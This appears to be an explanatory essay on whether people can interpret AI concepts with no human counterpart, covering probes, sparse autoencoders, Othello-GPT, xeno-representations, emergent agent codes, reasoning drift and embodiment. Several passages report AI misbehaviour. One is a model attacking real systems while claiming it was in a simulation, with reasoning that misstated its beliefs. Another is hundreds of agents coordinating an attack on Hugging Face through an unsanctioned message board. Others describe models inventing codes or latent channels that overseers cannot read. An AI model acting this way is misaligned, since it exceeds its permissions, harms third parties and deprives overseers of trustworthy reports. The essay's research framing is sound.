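# Can people interpret AI representations that do not share human perceptual and bodily concepts?

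## What it means for a machine's concept to have no human counterpart

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples, unlike older software, which followed rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit the examples, and in the process the network learns to sort its inputs by distinctions that nobody specified. People make some of the same distinctions. For instance, a language model (a network that learns to continue text) separates French from English. Other distinctions may have no match in human thought, because people form concepts through their senses, bodies and cultures, and a network has only indirect access to these, if any. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside networks, have not settled whether people can come to understand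 every distinction a network relies on.

Such a distinction is usually called a *concept*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and adds that it need not have a natural human description. If it had to have one, the definition would rule out concepts with no human counterpart before anyone looked inside a network.

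### Reading a network's activations

A language model cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each list then passes through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the numbers in the list. One component of the layer brings in information from other positions in the text, and another transforms the list using only the information already in it. The list at any point in this process is called an *activation*.

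A pattern in an activation counts as a *representation* when it tracks some regularity and the network uses it in later computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's further condition that the pattern must be able to misrepresent. For example, if a researcher copies the pattern for "dog" into the network's processing of a text about tax law, the network should become more likely to treat the text as being about dogs.

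A single number in the list often responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated to people, so most numbers do not stand for just one concept. The leading explanation is that networks store more concepts than the list has numbers, so concepts have to share them. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, not an established fact. Either way, researchers now look for *features*, which are components of a representation that they try to isolate and name. A feature is often a direction that runs across many of the numbers.

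Suppose an activation has three entries, and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) corresponds to "this text mentions a dog". To read this direction, we multiply each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction and add the results. The activation (3, 1, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, a strong reading. The activation (4, 2, −3) gives 2.4 + 0 − 2.4 = 0, which indicates that the text doesn't mention a dog. The first entry alone would be misleading, because it is larger for the second text.

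Researchers can find such a direction by training a simple classifier called a *probe*. They collect texts that mention dogs and texts that don't, record the network's activations, and train the probe to find the direction that best separates the two groups. Because a probe starts from a human label, it can only find what somebody thought to look for. A probe can also score well even if the network never uses the information, and it may be detecting something that merely tends to occur with dogs. To guard against an over-flexible probe, researchers can retrain it on random labels and compare the scores.

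Researchers can test whether the network uses the information through an *intervention*, in which they change the activation and observe the later behaviour. Subtracting 5 times the dog direction from (3, 1, 4) leaves (0, 1, 0), which has a dog reading of zero. If the network then stops answering questions about the dog, it was relying on that direction. If nothing changes, the result is less conclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

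*Sparse autoencoders* work in the opposite order. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary itself. In the toy case it might rewrite (3, 1, 4) as 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 1, 0), with every other feature in the dictionary at zero. In a standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

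where h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction, z the list of feature strengths, and λ the price for switching features on. Nobody supplies a label at this stage. Labels come afterwards, by a procedure that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe: a language model compares texts on which a feature is strong with texts on which it is weak and proposes what the strong ones share. A language model then marks other texts for the proposed concept, and the score is how well its marks agree with the feature.

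Peng and colleagues distinguish probes, which take a concept as input, from sparse autoencoders, which produce concepts as output. They concede that sparse autoencoders do badly at detecting concepts chosen in advance. On 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers using sparse autoencoder features did no better than classifiers using the raw activations. The case for sparse autoencoders is that they can find concepts nobody had listed. But these concepts are "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher did not know which ones would matter, and they may be as ordinary as surprise.

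A sparse autoencoder can find features without labels, but that is not enough to show anyone a non-human concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses one assumes that features are directions and that few are active at a time. Labelling the features then brings back human vocabulary. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and names each feature from a prepared list of words. This kind of matching can return the nearest word even where no word fits well.

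### The machine's set and the human's set

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sets to state the problem. Let C_M be the concepts a machine can work with and C_H the concepts a human interpreter understands. The two share the concepts in C_M ∩ C_H. The concepts in C_M \ C_H, which the machine uses and the person does not have, can be called *machine-specific*. Some of these belong to a smaller set, C_A, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien and which could also be called *untranslatable*: concepts that matter to the machine's computation and that people could not come to understand through any effort, translation or explanation. How far people can interpret the machine depends on the size and importance of C_A. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not measure it, but they conjecture that everything important in such a system is humanly understandable.

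This picture is simplified, partly because there is no single C_H. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of "intraepithelial", a word a doctor may need to follow a diagnosis but a patient may find meaningless. People also add concepts to C_H by learning them, so a concept that only machines have now can later be taught in schools.

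In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that close inspection would show differences even between concepts that people and machines seem to share. Their example is a single unit in a language model whose activation varied with how positive or negative a text was. Its discoverers called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather write *sentiment* with a small M attached, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has identified.

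### Four cases that are easy to confuse

When a researcher looks at an activation and cannot make sense of it, at least four different things may be going on.

A concept that seems to have no human counterpart may be a familiar one encoded in an unfamiliar way. The best-studied example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer with 512-entry activations, trained on transcripts of Othello. In this game, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they trap. The network saw only sequences of moves and was never told the rules or that there was a board. Early linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached about 75 per cent accuracy, against 62 per cent for always guessing the likeliest state of each square, so the network seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*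 (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the accuracy of linear probes rose to 99.5 per cent.

The player to move alternates between black and white, so a direction that means "mine" picks out black discs on one turn and white discs on the next, and no fixed direction for "black" can work. Nanda and colleagues intervened by adding the "mine" direction for a chosen square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the philosophical conclusion that the network could have stored the board in a form no simple probe could read, but did not. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure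 Across Linear Directions* (2026) shows that the many separate directions share a structure in which squares and disc ownership are separate components. The board does not explain everything the network does, because late in the game the network often has the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be read.

In other cases people lack a word. Hewitt and colleagues cite the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and cosy sort of sociability. English has no single term for it, but an English speaker can grasp it from a sentence or two. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* provides a machine example. It reports that a network trained on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye told men's eyes from women's with 86.5 per cent accuracy. Clinicians knew of no feature that would let them do it. "Male" and "female" are familiar words,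 but whatever the network detects in the photographs has no name. It may involve the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision, since on a separate set of photographs accuracy was 85.4 per cent for healthy eyes and 69.4 per cent where disease affected the fovea.

People may be able to learn this distinction. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at the task, but those ophthalmologists had not been taught what to look for. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) replies to a paper about the features that a person could use.

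People can learn some concepts only through training, because a definition is not enough. The standard example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. Researchers extracted concepts from it that were new to human chess and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues describe these concepts as "alien, but learnable", using "alien" in a weaker sense than Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. The researchers deliberately chose grandmasters because a concept is easiest to teach to someone who already has closely related knowledge. The same lesson would probably have failed with a beginner.

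The last category, untranslatable concepts, has candidates but no confirmed examples. Hewitt and colleagues suggest adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that look meaningless to people but drastically alter a network's output. They predict that people will not be able to reason about these. They may be right, but this is hard to establish because a failed lesson doesn't rule out a later successful one, which would take the concept out of C_A. The same difficulty applies to the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which astonished expert players. If a general idea lay behind the move, nobody has yet understood it, according to Hewitt and colleagues, but the right teacher might still be able to convey it.

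### Four tests of understanding

Sorting concepts into these cases requires a standard for what counts as understanding a concept. Four tests are in use, and their results conflict more often than one might expect.

*Naming* requires words that pick the concept out. Anybody can attach a new word to anything, and Hewitt and colleagues, who want researchers to coin many such words, grant that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. Marconato and colleagues set a stricter test by requiring that a shared name mean the same thing to the person and the machine. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each human concept, such as the colour or shape of an object in a picture. The person turns a knob and watches the machine's representation. The part of the representation named "colour" must respond only to the colour knob, and it must move steadily in one direction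 as the knob turns, so that the person can anticipate the change. Labels in the training data do not guarantee this. In one experiment, a network was trained to report only the shape and size of a figure, but its reports still contained information about the figure's position.

In the *predicting new cases* test, a person says whether the concept applies to a new input before checking the answer. Researchers score sparse autoencoder labels with a version of this test that uses a language model instead of a person.

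*Predicting the effect of an intervention* means saying in advance what the network will do if somebody strengthens or removes the concept. Othello-GPT clearly passes this test, because a person using the label "mine" can predict which moves an intervention will make legal in the network's output.

*Using the concept oneself* means doing something with it, as when a grandmaster uses it to find a better move. Copying AlphaGo's 37th move in the same position would not qualify, because the player would also need to know which other positions the move belongs in.

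The retinal network shows how a person can do well on some of these and badly on others. A doctor could say that the network tells male eyes from female ones, and predict that strengthening the feature for "male" would push the output towards "male". But the same doctor could only guess whether a new photograph showed a male or female eye.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to a small language model, Gemma. They trained only the numbers that represent the word, until asking for an answer of that kind produced one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking in ordinary English for "a lack answer" then reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on a different model, Gemini, where the median fell from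 37 sentences to 4. A person seeing "lack" used this way for the first time would not guess that it meant "brief" and would fail to predict either model's behaviour, although anyone who has read the result can now do so.

Longer descriptions have a similar weakness. Hewitt and colleagues trained another invented word to produce deliberately wrong answers, and Gemma described the word as meaning answers that were incomplete, cut off or incoherent. When Gemma's descriptions replaced the invented word, they pushed the model towards wrong answers more strongly than the training examples had. But a reader who trusted that explanation would expect broken sentences, not fluent false answers. The opposite problem arose with a word that made Gemma use "like" very often. A person can easily state that concept, but the model's own description of it produced only 32 per cent of the intended change.

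The last test is harder to apply when people can use tools. Marconato and colleagues mention colour-blind people, who cannot see certain differences between wavelengths of light. With an instrument that measures wavelength, a colour-blind person could sort new objects correctly and use the distinction without seeing it. That person passes the test if understanding may rely on tools. If understanding must include the experience of the colour, then some people cannot fully share certain concepts with other people, so the problem is not unique to machines.

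## The argument that some machine concepts lie beyond human understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand everything important in a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 33, he claims that nobody can read the huge matrices of numbers inside GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. He also claims that reading them would not help much, because what they hold is "very likely, incredibly alien" and would not translate well into human thinking. Better tools could refute the first claim without refuting the second.

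Yudkowsky gives no argument for alien contents in item 33, but item 32 contains part of one. He argues that words are only a trace of human thought and that the underlying processes never get into any dataset. A system that learned to imitate people from their words alone would therefore have to work out what people would say in its own way. This is a fair reason to expect a model to produce its words by an unfamiliar process, but a weaker reason to expect that people could never learn the concepts it uses in that process.

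*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) makes a much fuller case that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. It calls these *xeno-representations*, and together they are essentially Ayonrinde and Jaburi's set C_M \ C_H. The paper separates this claim from milder senses of "alien". An AI may be more capable than people, have goals that people don't share, or propose research that no scientist was likely to think of, but people could still understand all of this once somebody explained it.

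The term therefore covers any machine-specific concept, including one that people could learn next year. Pierucci and colleagues sometimes use it in a stronger sense, as when they describe dimensions of meaning "unavailable to humans". But they also hope that researchers will eventually understand some xeno-representations, which would be impossible if all were untranslatable. Only the stronger sense implies that some concepts are beyond human understanding, and most of their arguments support the weaker one.

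### Locating a representation without interpreting it

If a machine concept were beyond human understanding, it is unclear how anyone could tell it from noise. The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a similar difficulty about untranslatable languages, asking what grounds we could have for calling them languages at all. Pierucci and colleagues answer by separating designation from interpretation, which usually come together. Researchers *designate* a representation when they can locate it, measure when it is active, and intervene on it with consistent results. They *interpret* it when they can also say, in human concepts, what distinction it encodes.

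Researchers have both for the dog direction in the earlier toy example. Biologists who study sperm whales have mostly the first. They can measure the rhythm, tempo and ornamentation of the whales' calls, but they don't know what much of the calling is for. Pierucci and colleagues also compare their idea to Thomas Nagel's argument that objective knowledge of a bat leaves out what it is like to be one, although they are concerned with representation, not experience.

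They propose three criteria for a candidate xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
2. Intervening on it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of it, while the structure itself stays stable.

The second criterion amounts to a test of whether

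P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

where Z is the candidate, z its current value, δ the change that researchers make, and Y something they can measure in the output. The "do" means that researchers set the value themselves, and do not merely wait for it to occur. Y can be as odd as the chance that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter a. Because almost any large disturbance changes a network's output, researchers also have to compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. They should pick candidates on one set of data and test them on another, since anyone who searches through thousands of structures will find a few striking effects by luck.

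Only the third criterion concerns human understanding, and it requires only that people have failed to understand the representation so far. Othello-GPT's representation of the board would have come close to meeting all three criteria until Nanda and colleagues tried the label "mine". Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later receive an ordinary interpretation, so meeting their criteria makes a representation worth investigating but does not show that it is beyond human understanding.

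Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples and don't report finding a xeno-representation in any network. One invented feature responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture in which the object that first catches the eye turns out to be background. A person would probably call this "violated expectation". They suggest that the network might group the cases by something more specific, which that phrase only roughly describes.

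In another example, Pierucci and colleagues ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A network always has some halfway point, because any two lists of numbers of the same length can be averaged. The midpoint of (3, 1, 4) and (1, 5, 0) is (2, 3, 2), whatever the lists stand for. They note that the midpoint is interesting only if the network makes some stable use of it. Their simplest example is a representation that makes distant words share a letter. They concede that a person could describe this representation completely, so it is strange but not beyond understanding.

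Pierucci and colleagues discuss one real case at length. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulated network without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left real systems within reach. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked those systems. Making it clearer that the situation was real did not reliably stop the model, and Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues say explicitly that this is not evidence of a xeno-representation. The case does show that a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what drives it, but people easily understand the distinction at issue, between a simulation and the real internet.

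### Why researchers keep finding familiar concepts

Researchers keep reporting features for sentiment, truth, refusal, place and grammatical number, which is odd if networks are full of alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues call this a "Fermi paradox", after the physicist who is supposed to have asked why nobody had seen any aliens in so large a universe. They attribute this to how researchers search. Probes start from human concepts, and so do methods that score each unit in a network against a fixed list of visual concepts, or that take an English description of a personality trait and look for a direction to match. Even sparse autoencoders usually count as successful only if people can label the features.

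Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, make a similar observation from philosophy, that researchers who examine the internals of language models typically map what they find onto everyday psychological categories such as belief and desire. Friedman and Duede conclude instead that interpretability should rest more on behaviour.

The search-bias argument is a good reason not to take comfort from the record so far, since a survey conducted only in English will find only English speakers, however many other people live in the town. But the argument can't show that alien concepts exist. A competing explanation for the familiar results is that language models learn mostly from text that people wrote and so learn mostly human distinctions. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap for this reason.

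To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to start from structures that nobody chose in advance, keep those that affect behaviour, and count how many remain unexplained after every attempt to interpret them. Features from sparse autoencoders are an obvious starting point, but a feature without a good label may be a by-product of the autoencoder and not something the network uses. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments on formal languages in which such features tracked interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation. The results also depended heavily on how the experimenters trained the autoencoder. A long list of unlabelled features would therefore not separate the explanations unless researchers also tested whether changing those features changes the network's behaviour. Pierucci and colleagues outline a search of this kind but don't carry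 it out.

### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions inside a network than people could ever describe. Let Z be the set of all states a network could be in at one point in its processing. A *property* is any subset of Z, consisting of the states that have it. A *description* is any finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet, whether in English, mathematical notation or computer code.

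One can list all possible descriptions from shortest to longest, with those of equal length in alphabetical order. Each description then has a whole number as its position, so mathematicians call the set of descriptions *countable*. Since each description picks out at most one property, the properties that have descriptions are countable too.

If Z is infinite, its subsets are not countable. Suppose someone claims that a list P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on contains every property. We can choose different states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and define a new property Q that contains each zₙ exactly when Pₙ does not. Q disagrees with every Pₙ about zₙ, so Q is missing from the list. The same construction works on any other list, so some properties of the network's states have no finite description in any language.

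The proof is correct, but the same reasoning applies to the temperature of a bath. If the temperature is treated as a real number, the bath also has uncountably many properties, nearly all of them indescribable, yet this does not show that baths have concepts beyond human understanding. The argument gives no reason to think that the indescribable properties have any effect. Pierucci and colleagues grant this. They say that most subsets are arbitrary divisions of the space rather than representations, and that whether any representation falls outside human concepts is an empirical question.

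A network's code and learned numbers fit in a finite computer file, which specifies everything the network computes. Any distinction that affects its output therefore has a finite description, consisting of the file and a note of where to look. The possible files are countable for the same reason that descriptions are, so digital networks cannot represent the indescribable properties any more than people can. The first criterion for a xeno-representation leads to the same result, because a written procedure for finding something repeatedly is a finite description of it.

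Pierucci and colleagues anticipate part of this, noting that a real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so Z has a finite number of states, N, and there are 2ᴺ properties. Each property can in principle be described by a table that lists yes or no for every state, but the table may be impractically long. An activation with three on-or-off entries has 8 states and 2⁸ = 256 properties, and 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. An activation with 512 entries of 16 bits each has 2⁸¹⁹² states, or roughly 10²⁴⁶⁶, so the table would need far more bits than the observable universe has atoms. Few properties have a much shorter description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than properties. Fewer than one in a thousand can be described in a way that is more than ten bits shorter than the table.

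But the network can't use those properties either. A network with a billion learned numbers of 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits. Every distinction it computes can be described in roughly that many bits or fewer, so it is among the tiny minority of properties that are easy to describe by this standard. Counting properties, whether their number is finite or infinite, therefore shows almost nothing about the ones a trained network uses.

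A second mathematical argument in the paper has the same gap. Theorems show that sufficiently large transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, whether or not people can understand it. A transformer could therefore contain unintelligible distinctions, but the theorems don't show whether training produces them.

### How much a claim about length supports

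The remaining claim is that a concept's description could be too long for people to understand. Sixteen billion bits is two gigabytes, or about two thousand books, and a person who read them all would understand little more than before. If a network used a distinction that had no description much shorter than this, people could not understand it, even though the description existed.

The length of a description depends on the available vocabulary, however. The word "mine" shortened the description of Othello-GPT's board, and mathematics and medicine have many terms that replace much longer descriptions. So a distinction that takes a thousand pages to describe today may not always need that many.

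Ordinary human concepts also have very long descriptions when they are defined in unsuitable terms. No one can write down which combinations of pixel values make a picture of a dog, but small children learn to recognise dogs from a few examples. People can learn such concepts if the human brain can pick up the pattern, and the length of an explicit definition is a poor guide to that. Short descriptions can mislead too. "This string of a thousand digits contains an odd number of sevens" is clear, and anyone can check it by counting, but nobody can see at a glance whether it is true.

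In practice, the amount of material already limits what people can follow, even when it involves no alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, but the volume made it hard to reconstruct what had happened.

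The more worrying possibility is that a human description captures a machine concept only approximately and leaves part of it out. The label "violated expectation", for example, roughly fits the invented feature discussed earlier. Somebody who knew that label could predict the network's behaviour in most cases but would be wrong wherever the label and the feature differ, and correcting the label might take an endless list of exceptions. Pierucci and colleagues point out that safety tests look for dangers that people have already named, such as deception and power-seeking. A network could act on a distinction that those names only partly cover, which would matter a great deal even if people could in principle learn every part of the distinction. Researchers can try to measure how much a description leaves out, for instance with natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in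 words and then try to rebuild it from the description.

### Codes that agents invent

The arguments so far show that networks could hold concepts foreign to people but give little reason to think they do. Communication between networks is one way such concepts could arise. When networks learn to cooperate and are rewarded only for success, a message only has to be useful to the partner. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that such training could also reshape what the networks represent. They cite experiments in which agents came to represent certain attributes more strongly when their communication code divided up their world by those attributes, and in which partners' representations grew more alike.

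In the best-known demonstration of unreadable codes, *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks from scratch on a guessing game. A-BOT was given an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, which makes 64 possible objects. Q-BOT had to identify two of these attributes, such as colour and style, by exchanging initially meaningless symbols with A-BOT over two rounds.

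The networks solved the game perfectly on the objects they trained with, but their codes varied with the rules. When each had 64 symbols, A-BOT mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. The pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both stood for a red, filled triangle. This code worked poorly on objects held back from training, where Q-BOT got both attributes right only 25.6 per cent of the time. When Q-BOT had 3 symbols and A-BOT had 12, one for each attribute value, the code was still hard to read because the meaning of A-BOT's second symbol depended on the first. Accuracy on new objects was 38.5 per cent.

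Kottur and colleagues then cut A-BOT's vocabulary to 4 symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Q-BOT used one symbol to ask about colour, another for shape and a third for style, and A-BOT's answers kept the same meaning from round to round. People could read this code, and accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4 per cent.

Sceptics and believers can both cite this experiment. The networks developed readable codes only when the experimenters forced them to, which supports the worry that success alone doesn't keep communication intelligible. But even the unreadable code described familiar concepts, such as red triangles. Kottur and colleagues could work out what its symbols stood for, and the code was hard to read because the networks had assigned the symbols arbitrarily.

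*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication between language models, notes that the older experiments used fairly small networks that learned their code together, whereas language models start with large stores of existing representations. Language models can nevertheless invent codes without further training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had models that handle both images and text play a game in which one describes a picture and another picks it out from ten. They asked the describing model to invent a concise language. With descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o playing both parts identified 89 per cent of flags when it used its invented language and 79 per cent when it used ordinary English.

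Fifteen people then tried to pick out invented flags from GPT-4o's descriptions without knowing the code. They were right 85 per cent of the time with ordinary English and 43 per cent with the concise language. A second copy of GPT-4o, which also had not seen the code, scored 97 and 71 per cent. The scores dropped partly because the English descriptions had up to five words and the concise ones only one. People's 43 per cent is still well above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. When Carmeli and colleagues instead asked for a language that outsiders could not follow, people understood it even less well.

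The concise languages also came with dictionaries in plain English. In one of them, a "zorp" is a cylinder with a matte finish, a "plok" is a small cube, and a "snarp" is a zorp and a plok close together. English has no word for a snarp, but people can quickly learn what one is from the definition. Pressure for short messages also doesn't always make them hard for people to understand. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports that models trained on simulated picture games to prefer the shorter of two equally successful messages communicated more efficiently with people as the games went on.

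A stronger case comes from models that were not asked to invent anything. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct final answers. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study whether this training pulls the written reasoning away from human language. Some of the drift they describe is only an irritating style, such as "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Some is much worse, such as the fragment "Ear illusions", found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 during an evaluation. Sullivan and Koller also cite work in which deleting the illegible parts of models' reasoning made the models' answers considerably worse, so the models were apparently using text that people could not follow.

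They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where x is a question, P gives the probability that people would write each possible piece of reasoning and answer, and E takes the average over questions. KL is a standard measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities, and it grows very large when the model almost never writes something that people often write. Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding correct answers sets no limit on drift, because the reward does not depend on the reasoning. Training a model to copy worked examples does set one. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

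That last theorem does not prove that better models must become unreadable. Suppose people get a problem right half the time, and a model writes the same reasoning people would but gives the wrong answer only once in a thousand attempts. Its drift is about 2.8. If it errs once in a million attempts, its drift is about 6.2, and the drift rises without limit as the errors disappear, although every sentence of reasoning is still plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if reasoning that leads people to wrong answers now comes before right ones, its meaning must have changed. That may be so, but then the problem is that the text no longer reflects how the model reached its answer, not that it expresses a concept people lack.

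Sullivan and Koller's experiments are more informative. They trained three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school mathematics problems, using rewards in some runs and having the models copy worked solutions in others. To measure readability, they cut each piece of reasoning short at ten points and had three other language models guess the answer from the fragment alone. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned by reward was harder to follow than reasoning learned by copying, even when the two versions were about equally accurate. Qwen showed practically no difference. It could already solve many of the problems and mainly needed to learn to stop after answering, so they conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover something new.

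Llama and Gemma models trained by reward from the same starting point were also worse at following one another's reasoning than models trained by copying were. Each run seems to have drifted in its own direction, which suggests separate habits of expression more than a shared machine language. The study is limited because it used one dataset and models far smaller than the leading ones, and the readers were models, not people.

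Some developers now let language models communicate without words. One model can pass another its *KV cache*, the store of intermediate numbers that a transformer keeps about text it has already processed. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), this increases bandwidth but prevents third parties from reading the exchange. It is not always clear how much information the models exchange, though. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the message about the current problem with one about a different problem. On a set of mathematics problems, the right message raised a small Qwen model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the wrong message raised it by 8.33, so only 6.67 points came from what the message contained about the problem at hand. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) finds that the content matters most when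 the sender has information that the receiver needs and lacks.

A bystander cannot read a message of this kind, just as they cannot read any activation, but researchers can study both with the same tools. For example, as part of their audit, Zhang and Emu test whether a probe can predict from the message alone whether the sender's own answer was correct.

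## The argument that concepts depend on having a body

Many psychologists and philosophers think that having a body that senses and acts shapes the concepts people form, an idea known as *embodiment*. People see, touch, get hungry and lose their balance, but language models don't. If these psychologists and philosophers are right, a model that has only processed text might form concepts that people cannot understand.

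Discussions of embodiment often confuse two claims. The *acquisition claim* is that a learner needs a body to acquire human concepts. The *interpretation claim* is that a person can understand only concepts related to their own bodily experience. Most of the debate about embodiment and AI concerns the acquisition claim, but only the interpretation claim would prevent people from understanding a machine's concepts.

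If nobody can fully have the concept of an itch without having itched, then a language model lacks the concept or has only part of it. Nothing follows from this about whether people can understand concepts specific to machines.

The interpretation claim follows from the acquisition claim only under two further assumptions. The first is that networks form their own concepts from conditions people don't share, such as having processed billions of pages and nothing else. The second is that nobody can understand a concept without sharing the conditions that produced it. The second assumption is doubtful even among people, since a historian can explain what honour meant to duellists without having wanted to fight a duel.

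The claim that acquiring concepts requires a body also has to be limited to some concepts. If every possible concept required a body, a network without one would have no concepts for people to misunderstand.

### Abstract ideas built from bodily ones

Lakoff and Johnson (1980) argue in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* that people understand even quantity partly through their bodies, though quantity is a harder case for embodiment than itches are. They hold that people understand some concepts directly, such as up and down, containers, and eating, and understand most abstract concepts through metaphors that borrow from these.

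English speakers say that incomes rise, sales fall and the number of errors is low, although no number is literally higher up than another. Lakoff and Johnson call this metaphor MORE IS UP and trace it to a common experience: when we add things to a pile, the top of the pile rises. "Up" also stands for happiness ("my spirits rose"), because happy people tend to stand erect, and for control, because the winner of a fight usually ends up on top. In "that's up in the air", it stands for not knowing, because something floating is harder to locate and grasp than something on the ground. These different experiences explain why "up" can stand for both happiness and not knowing, which might puzzle someone who had only a list of the pairings.

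Lakoff and Johnson conclude that nobody can comprehend a metaphor apart from its basis in experience. A table that matches "more" with "up" shows how the metaphor is structured but not how people understand it. They were writing about people, but the interpretation claim needs a similar assumption. If a network built its abstract concepts on something other than human physical experience, perhaps we could list the correspondences and still not understand them.

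Lakoff and Johnson's own examples make this argument less convincing, because they count culture as experience too. In their metaphor ARGUMENT IS WAR, people attack positions, defend them and sometimes surrender. Most people who talk this way have never fought in a war and know about it from books, films and other people. So the experience behind a metaphor can be second-hand, and a person might learn the basis of a machine's concept second-hand too. Lakoff and Johnson also admit that they have barely begun working out how to represent these experiential bases, which makes it hard to say what a person who lacked one would be missing.

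*Perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 1999) proposes a way that concepts could develop from experience. When someone hears a cat purr, the sound produces a pattern of activity in the brain's sensory areas. Attention selects part of this pattern, and memory stores it. Memories of many purrs gradually form what Barsalou calls a *simulator*, which can partly reactivate the same sensory areas when no cat is present. In this theory, people think about purring by running the simulator. They also develop simulators for movements such as lifting and inner states such as hunger, and combine simulators to think about abstract things. As evidence, Barsalou cites findings that damage to the visual system disrupts people's thinking about birds, which they know mainly by sight.

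The rival view is that people think in *amodal* symbols, which don't resemble what they stand for, just as the word "chair" doesn't resemble a chair. Barsalou classes many neural networks as amodal too. Their training starts from random numbers, so two networks can end up with different internal patterns for the same input. But this is a difference in how the networks encode distinctions, and, as with Othello-GPT's board, they can draw the same distinctions despite it.

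Barsalou's theory that thinking re-runs perception is too flexible to give an obvious reason why a particular machine concept should be out of people's reach. If the theory is right, people can think only with what their own senses supply, which seems to imply that they can't interpret AI representations that don't share human perceptual and bodily concepts. But the theory also has to account for everything people already think about, including mathematics, so Barsalou lets simulators, the mental systems that re-run perception, combine without limit.

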